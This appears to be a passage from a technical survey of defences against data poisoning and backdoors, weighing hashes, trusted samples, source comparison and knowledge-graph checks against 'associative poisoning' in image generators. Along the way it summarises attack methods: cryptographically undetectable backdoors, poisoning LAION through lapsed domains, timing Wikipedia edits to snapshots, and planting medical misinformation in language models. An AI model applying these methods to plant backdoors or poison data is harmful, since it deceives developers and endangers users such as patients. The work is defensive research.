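Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. In one of their experiments on image classifiers, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The classifier then tended to label any picture with an added hat as a cat, even though the altered training pictures were plausible and correctly labeled. In another case, they left the training data unchanged. The classifier had already learned from ImageNet's own pictures of tennis balls to answer "tennis ball" when someone added a ball to an unrelated picture.

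These are examples and not a formal proof of impossibility, but similar reasoning applies directly to associations. Suppose that an attacker swaps real portraits until hats and eyeglasses have an MCC of 0.4. Some honest collection could have exactly the same joint distribution. If a test sees only a random sample from one of the two,

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{poisoned})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{honest, same distribution}).$$

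The test cannot flag the poisoned collection more often than it wrongly flags the clean one. To do better, the defender needs to know from another source how strong the association should be, or to find some trace of the tampering, such as thousands of duplicated files.

#### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by their assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation, and others assume that the trigger is small. One assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help the model with clean ones. Another group assumes that the clean data has strong features, each shared by more examples than the attacker can alter. Each defence can fail when its assumption is false.

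Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on pictures with a certain feature, such as its confidence in their labels, when exactly $k$ of the training pictures have that feature. The strength of the feature is then

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the effect of adding one more such picture. The assumption is sensible because a backdoor works only if the trigger has a strong effect on the model. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

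They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eight poisoning setups. For each, they trained 100,000 small classifiers on random parts of the poisoned data and used the results to estimate which pictures shared the strongest feature. They removed the most suspicious 10% of the pictures (20% in one setup) and trained a new classifier on the rest. Its accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 83% to 85%, compared with 11% to 76% without the defence.

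The method needs no clean data, but a defender who cannot train 19 clean copies of an image generator certainly cannot train 100,000 copies on suspect data. It is also not clearly better than other methods. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help with clean ones, was slightly more accurate on triggered pictures in six of the eight setups. In another setup, the earlier method reached only 71%, compared with 85% for the new one.

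The assumption about strength can fail even when the backdoor works well. In one setup with 5% of the data poisoned, each random half of the data contained so many triggered pictures that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero until Khaddaj and colleagues reduced the random samples from half to 30% of the data. Associative poisoning seems to fit the assumption even less well, because the planted association can be weaker than many natural ones.

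### Backdoors that stay hidden beside a clean model

Even a clean model for comparison would not be enough to detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the client can examine.

In the first case, the client can only send inputs and read the answers. The company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that its answers change only for inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key. Even a client who can query both the original and the altered classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does, and it does not cover a client who inspects the weights.

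The second result covers clients who have all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof applies to a method called random Fourier features and to a type of network with one hidden layer. In both, the first layer's weights are random draws from a known distribution, so the backdoor stays hidden even though the client can generate as many clean models for comparison as needed.

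*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the random-features version with ordinary scientific software, which shows that the construction is practical. Its statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but a handful of such results adds little to the proof, which covers every efficient test.

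*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues add that, in the random-features version, someone without the secret key can efficiently produce even stronger manipulated inputs, so the undetectable backdoor gives its owner no special power.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger networks with a cryptographic technique that scrambles programs to make them unreadable. The technique is still far too slow for practical use. As Bogdanov and colleagues observe, it also requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models do not.

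Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem for deep networks is stronger in one respect, because it holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses $n$ input values into $m$, the honest and backdoored models differ by a total variation distance of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. But the theorem requires that the first layer be random and stay fixed during training, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much. It does not cover image generators whose first layer is trained, as it normally is.

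None of these results implies that a changed association is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor can affect only inputs that almost never occur in ordinary data, and they doubt that an attacker could create one by poisoning the data alone. A planted association has to appear in a generator's ordinary output to have any effect, so a defender who had enough clean twins and knew which pair to measure could find it if the shift were large compared with seed-to-seed variation.

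## What can stand in for a clean reference

Defenders who cannot train a clean twin usually have something else to compare with, even if only an old copy of the data or a few hundred pictures of their own. The least demanding substitutes need only the files and some records about them, while others need labelled features and a trustworthy account of what the associations should be.

### Records of origin

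Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures, by spending $60 on lapsed domains. They asked maintainers to publish a SHA-256 hash of every picture as first collected, so that later users can discard any download that doesn't match. Six datasets now include such hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the download requests they recorded.

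This check needs no labels, and the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker changed. But it can discard a lot of usable data, because a hash also stops matching when a website resizes or re-encodes a picture. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues revisited the 3.3 million web addresses in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018. They found 2.9 million pictures still online, but only 1.1 million with the original hash, so a user who required matching hashes would keep a third of the dataset. If websites that alter their pictures tend to show different things from those that don't, discarding the mismatches could also change which features occur together.

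Perceptual hashes still match after resizing and other small edits, but an attacker can make a poisoned picture whose hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues therefore don't consider these hashes a real defence.

A changed picture is stronger evidence if the domain also has a new owner. To find out whether anyone had already used the attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains with both signs. In LAION-400M, where about 180 million pictures had changed, they examined a few thousand domains and found none that looked malicious. In Conceptual Captions, only one domain with more than ten pictures fitted the pattern, and its new owner was serving advertisements.

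A dated snapshot is useful if the tampering began later, because the defender can compare the joint frequencies in the old and new versions. But the date doesn't show that the snapshot was clean. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited pages just before they were copied could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles in the copy, even if moderators soon removed it from the live site. They suggested holding each copy for a day and applying the moderators' corrections before release, since they estimated that moderators reverse about 90% of malicious edits within a day. This delay would help much less against associative poisoning, because a moderator looking at a single unedited photograph would find nothing to correct.

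More recent guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), written with the FBI and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers the whole history of a dataset. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations sign the original data cryptographically, that anyone who revises the data sign the revision, and that an append-only ledger record every change. It also recommends content credentials, which are signed metadata about a media file's origin and edits.

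According to the guidance, this metadata alone doesn't establish whether the content is true. It helps even less against associative poisoning, because every replacement can be a genuine photograph with an accurate history, and the attacker misleads only by choosing which photographs to use. Signed records can still help, because they let the defender group the photographs by contributor.

### Duplicated pictures

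An attacker who runs out of pictures with a rare combination of features may use some more than once, as probably happened in the experiments by Mohus and colleagues. The defender can find the copies by hashing the decoded pixels of every picture and grouping the pictures whose hashes match.

In the example with cheekbones and sex, the attacker would have to repeat both the men with high cheekbones and the women without them, and those women would each appear more than three times on average.

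The duplicates would also reveal the target. Every duplicated picture would show either a man with high cheekbones or a woman without them, so the MCC among the duplicates would be 1. A defender who measured the MCC of every labelled pair among the duplicates would find sex and high cheekbones ranked highest.

Deleting the extra copies would not repair the dataset, because the attacker has also removed most of the women with high cheekbones and all the men without them. With one copy of each picture left, the MCC would fall only from 0.94 to about 0.88. But the marginal frequencies would shift, with the share of pictures with high cheekbones dropping from 45% to 37% and the share of men from 42% to 31%. A defender who knew the correct frequencies could then detect the tampering by counting single features.

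Duplicates also have innocent causes, since popular pictures appear on many websites. Many exact copies from one contributor are much more suspicious than the same picture on many unrelated sites. A set without duplicates may still be poisoned, and exact hashing misses copies saved in a different format.

### A small trusted sample

Suppose that a hospital has 500 scans that its own staff collected and labelled. It can use them to estimate how strongly a diagnosis and sex should go together, then compare this estimate with the association in a much larger set from outside. Fisher's z, the conversion used earlier to plan pairwise tests, gives the standard error of the difference:

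$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-3}+\frac{1}{n-3}},$$

where $m$ is the number of trusted pictures and $n$ the number of suspect ones. If $n$ is very large, the second fraction almost disappears, so the trusted sample limits the precision. With 500 trusted pictures, the margin of error for a weak association is about 0.09 in the MCC. The defender would have an 80% chance of noticing a shift of about 0.13 in one named pair, or about 0.22 if testing all 780 pairs. Labelling more suspect pictures would hardly help, while quadrupling the trusted sample would halve these numbers.

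Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues use the training set as the reference for PaD. A trusted sample could replace the training set, but PaD needs tens of thousands of images to give stable values, so the MCC is the better choice for a sample of 500.

The trusted pictures have to come from the population that the suspect data is supposed to represent. Even a difference in one marginal frequency can mislead the defender. Suppose a disease affects 20% of men and 10% of women. In a group that is half men, the MCC between being male and having the disease is 0.14. If the trusted sample came from a clinic where 90% of patients were men, the MCC would be 0.08, even though the disease rates in each sex are the same.

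The odds ratio doesn't have this problem:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}.$$

The odds ratio is 2.25 in both groups, so it is a better measure when the marginal frequencies differ for a known and harmless reason. It still responds to associative poisoning, which changes all four counts. However, it cannot correct for every difference between populations. For example, if the clinic treats mostly older patients and the disease affects the sexes differently in old age, the clinic's true odds ratio will be different.

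Comparing a generator's output with trusted photographs is harder, because generators tend to weaken associations even when trained on clean data. A defender who expected CelebA's own MCC of -0.24 between cheekbones and sex would raise a false alarm on clean models of both types.

The direction of the change is more informative. In the poisoned models, the average became positive. Ordinary weakening would not explain a change of sign, although seed-to-seed variation could when the association is weak. The planted change for olive oil and eggs would be much harder for a defender to detect, because it looks exactly like slight weakening.

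Another danger is that the trusted sample is not clean. If the hospital picked its 500 scans from the same public collection as the rest, those scans would probably contain the planted association too, and the comparison would not reveal it.

### Comparing data sources

A defender with no trusted sample may still know who supplied each picture. If only one contributor tampered with their share, the associations in that share should differ from those in the others. In an invented example, five hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, half of them from men, and 200 of each hospital's patients have a certain diagnosis.

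| Hospital | Men with the diagnosis | Women with the diagnosis | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 | 96 | 0.02 |
| B | 96 | 104 | -0.02 |
| C | 106 | 94 | 0.03 |
| D | 94 | 106 | -0.03 |
| E | 180 | 20 | 0.40 |
| All five | 580 | 420 | 0.08 |

The MCC of the combined data is only 0.08, which few people would find remarkable. Counting men or diagnoses in each hospital would reveal nothing, because those totals are identical. But hospital E's MCC is far from the others, and a simple test confirms that chance is not a plausible explanation. Let $z_i$ be the converted MCC of hospital $i$ and $\bar z$ the average of all five. Since each hospital has the same number of scans, the test statistic is

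$$Q=(1000-3)\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_i-\bar z)^2\approx146.$$

If all five hospitals had the same underlying association, $Q$ would average about 4 and exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty.

The same comparison would be very effective in the test where Mohus and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed share of the training set. If the attacker supplied a tenth of the pictures and replaced almost every mismatch in that tenth, the MCC there would be close to 1, while the MCC of the whole set would rise by only about 0.1. A defender who knew which pictures came from the attacker's source would need to label only a few dozen of them. Mohus and colleagues didn't try this comparison.

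A low p-value shows that the sources differ, but an honest hospital can differ from the rest. Hospital E might run a clinic that takes referrals of men with this disease from the other hospitals. With 100,000 scans from each hospital, even a harmless difference of 0.02 would be highly significant. The defender needs to know how much honest sources usually vary, and five sources are too few to estimate that well. If the MCC of honest hospitals had a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of 0.40 would not be very unusual. The defender can therefore use the comparison to decide which contributor to question, then look for an explanation in how that contributor collected the data.

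The method also fails when one source supplies nearly all the images. If hospital E provided 90% of the scans, the combined MCC would be about 0.36, and the four honest hospitals would look like the outliers. The same would happen if one attacker controlled most of the sources. The MCC for a contributor of only 50 pictures has a margin of error of about 0.28, so a moderate planted association could easily go unnoticed.

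For data from the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to tamper with many sites. They leave the details to future work, and note that the websites face a consensus problem like a blockchain's. The rule would help little against associative poisoning, because a picture can be genuine and widely published and still be part of a misleading selection. It would also favour popular pictures, which may have associations of their own.

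### The public base model

People who publish image generators often start from a public model and fine-tune it, so a defender can sometimes download the original. If the publisher claims to offer an unchanged copy, the defender only needs to compare the hashes of the two files, and any difference needs an explanation.

When a model is openly a fine-tuned version of another, the defender can subtract the original weights from the new ones. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* planted false biomedical facts in a language model by changing just 1.1% of its weights, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The method was tested on 1,025 false statements. Ordinary performance tests would have missed such an edit, but a comparison with the original weights would have shown exactly which ones had changed. EvilEdit also edits only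 a small number of parameters, so it should be visible in the same way. However, ordinary fine-tuning can alter almost every weight slightly, which could obscure an earlier edit.

Weights are much less informative about a changed association, because nobody knows what such a change looks like in them. The defender can instead compare outputs, giving both models the same prompts and starting noise. After light fine-tuning, the two models will often produce similar pictures, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that each feature appears in half the pictures, and that a picture counts as a match if it has both features or neither. If only 10% of the pictures change between match and mismatch from one model to the other, the defender needs about a fifth as many pictures as with unrelated samples from the two models.

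The shared starting point also removes much of the seed-to-seed variation, because both models inherit the same quirks from the original training. Fine-tuning adds some variation of its own, which a defender can estimate by fine-tuning the base model several times on harmless data of the same general kind. This usually takes far less compute than training clean twins from scratch. Nobody seems to have tested how well this approach would work on associative poisoning.

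Two models can also agree because both are poisoned. In its guidance, the NSA asks developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build, to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. An honest developer can sign that statement about a poisoned dataset if they don't know it is poisoned.

The comparison can also raise false alarms, because fine-tuning is meant to change a model. Someone who trains a portrait generator on photographs of a 1950s office will strengthen the link between men and neckties without meaning harm. The defender needs some idea of what the new data contained before judging whether a shift is suspicious.

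### Outside knowledge

Published facts can serve as a reference even when nobody has a clean dataset or model. The clearest evidence comes from medical language models. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (AHRQ PSNet, 2025) summarises a Nature Medicine study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the work, the dataset was the Pile and an AI wrote the false text.

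Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give the main results. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. TechSpot quotes the researchers as finding that the poisoned models also matched the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. An attack on a few topics can leave most exam questions unaffected, so a good benchmark score gives almost no reassurance about this kind of poisoning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* reaches the same conclusion and advises hospitals to check outputs against biomedical knowledge bases as well.

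Alber and colleagues built such a check with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their program recognises medical terms in the model's answer and compares them with the graph. An answer is suspect if its claims have no support in the graph.

The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this detection rate (the recall) with the share of flagged items that really are harmful (the precision), was 85.7%. From these two numbers one can work out the precision:

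$$\text{precision}=\frac{F_1\times\text{recall}}{2\times\text{recall}-F_1}=\frac{0.857\times0.919}{2\times0.919-0.857}\approx0.80.$$

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The proportion would probably be higher in ordinary use, because most answers from a slightly poisoned model are harmless. The flags may still be useful to a hospital, since a doctor can review the flagged answers. But a flag alone doesn't show that anyone poisoned the model, because language models also make false statements without tampering.

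This approach works because misinformation consists of statements that are each false on their own, but associative poisoning changes how often true combinations appear. If a generator produces a diagnosis mostly in men, a check against a graph that links the disease to both sexes would accept every picture. The defender needs numbers, such as the disease's rates in men and women from a national registry, which would be enough to fill in the expected two-by-two table for any given share of men.

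Registries describe populations, though, and a dataset may legitimately differ from the population. Scans from a cancer hospital will contain far more tumours than scans from the general public, and who gets a scan may depend on sex and age. A defender could look up how often lung disease affects men, but for many features, such as high cheekbones among celebrities, nobody has published any numbers.

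### Flagging extreme pairs and making them independent

Mohus and colleagues propose a defence that needs labels but no clean reference. The first stage flags the pairs of labelled features with the most extreme associations. The second makes the features in each flagged pair independent by resampling, relabelling or running associative poisoning in reverse.

Mohus and colleagues name three limitations. The method needs labels, which are hard to get for many datasets. Making several pairs independent may require discarding so many pictures that the remaining set is less useful. And most datasets have natural associations, some stronger than a planted one. They did not test the proposal, so there is no evidence of how often it would find the right pair.

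The third limitation looks the most serious, because the first stage always flags some pairs. A defender who flags the top 5% of 780 pairs will flag 39 even in a clean dataset, and many of those will be associations that any good generator ought to learn.

Beards show what the second stage would do to one of these. Take an invented set of 500 men and 500 women, in which 200 men and 2 women have beards. The MCC is 0.49, which could easily put the pair near the top of the list. To make the features independent while keeping both marginal frequencies, the set would need 101 bearded men and 101 bearded women:

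| | Honest data | After enforcing independence |
|---|---|---|
| Men with beards | 200 | 101 |
| Women with beards | 2 | 101 |
| Men without beards | 300 | 399 |
| Women without beards | 498 | 399 |

A generator that learned this set faithfully would give beards to about one woman in five. The defender would also have to find 99 more pictures of bearded women or repeat the two existing ones about fifty times each, which would create the kind of duplicates that a search for poisoning should catch.

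Deleting pictures is no better. The defender could delete 199 of the 200 bearded men, but that would remove almost all beards from the set. Deleting beardless women instead would leave 505 pictures, only five of which show women. Changing the labels would have no effect on the generators that Mohus and colleagues tested, because they learned from the pictures alone, and it would teach false labels to a generator that also learns from labels.

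Independence can be the wrong goal even when the flagged pair is the planted one. In CelebA, the true MCC for cheekbones and sex is -0.24. Reducing the MCC from 0.94 to zero would be a big improvement, but it would erase the natural association along with the planted one.

With the small trusted dataset that Mohus and colleagues suggest adding, the defender could restore the correct association instead of removing it, by giving each picture in cell $ij$ of the two-by-two table the weight

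$$w_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}^{\text{trusted}}}{P_{ij}^{\text{suspect}}}.$$

Bearded men would then keep a weight of about 1 if nobody had tampered with that pair of attributes. In the extreme attack on cheekbones and sex, each remaining woman with high cheekbones would get a weight of almost 11, so a few thousand pictures would have to represent nearly a third of the dataset. The attacker removed all the men without high cheekbones, so reweighting could not restore them, and the defender would have to find new pictures of such men.
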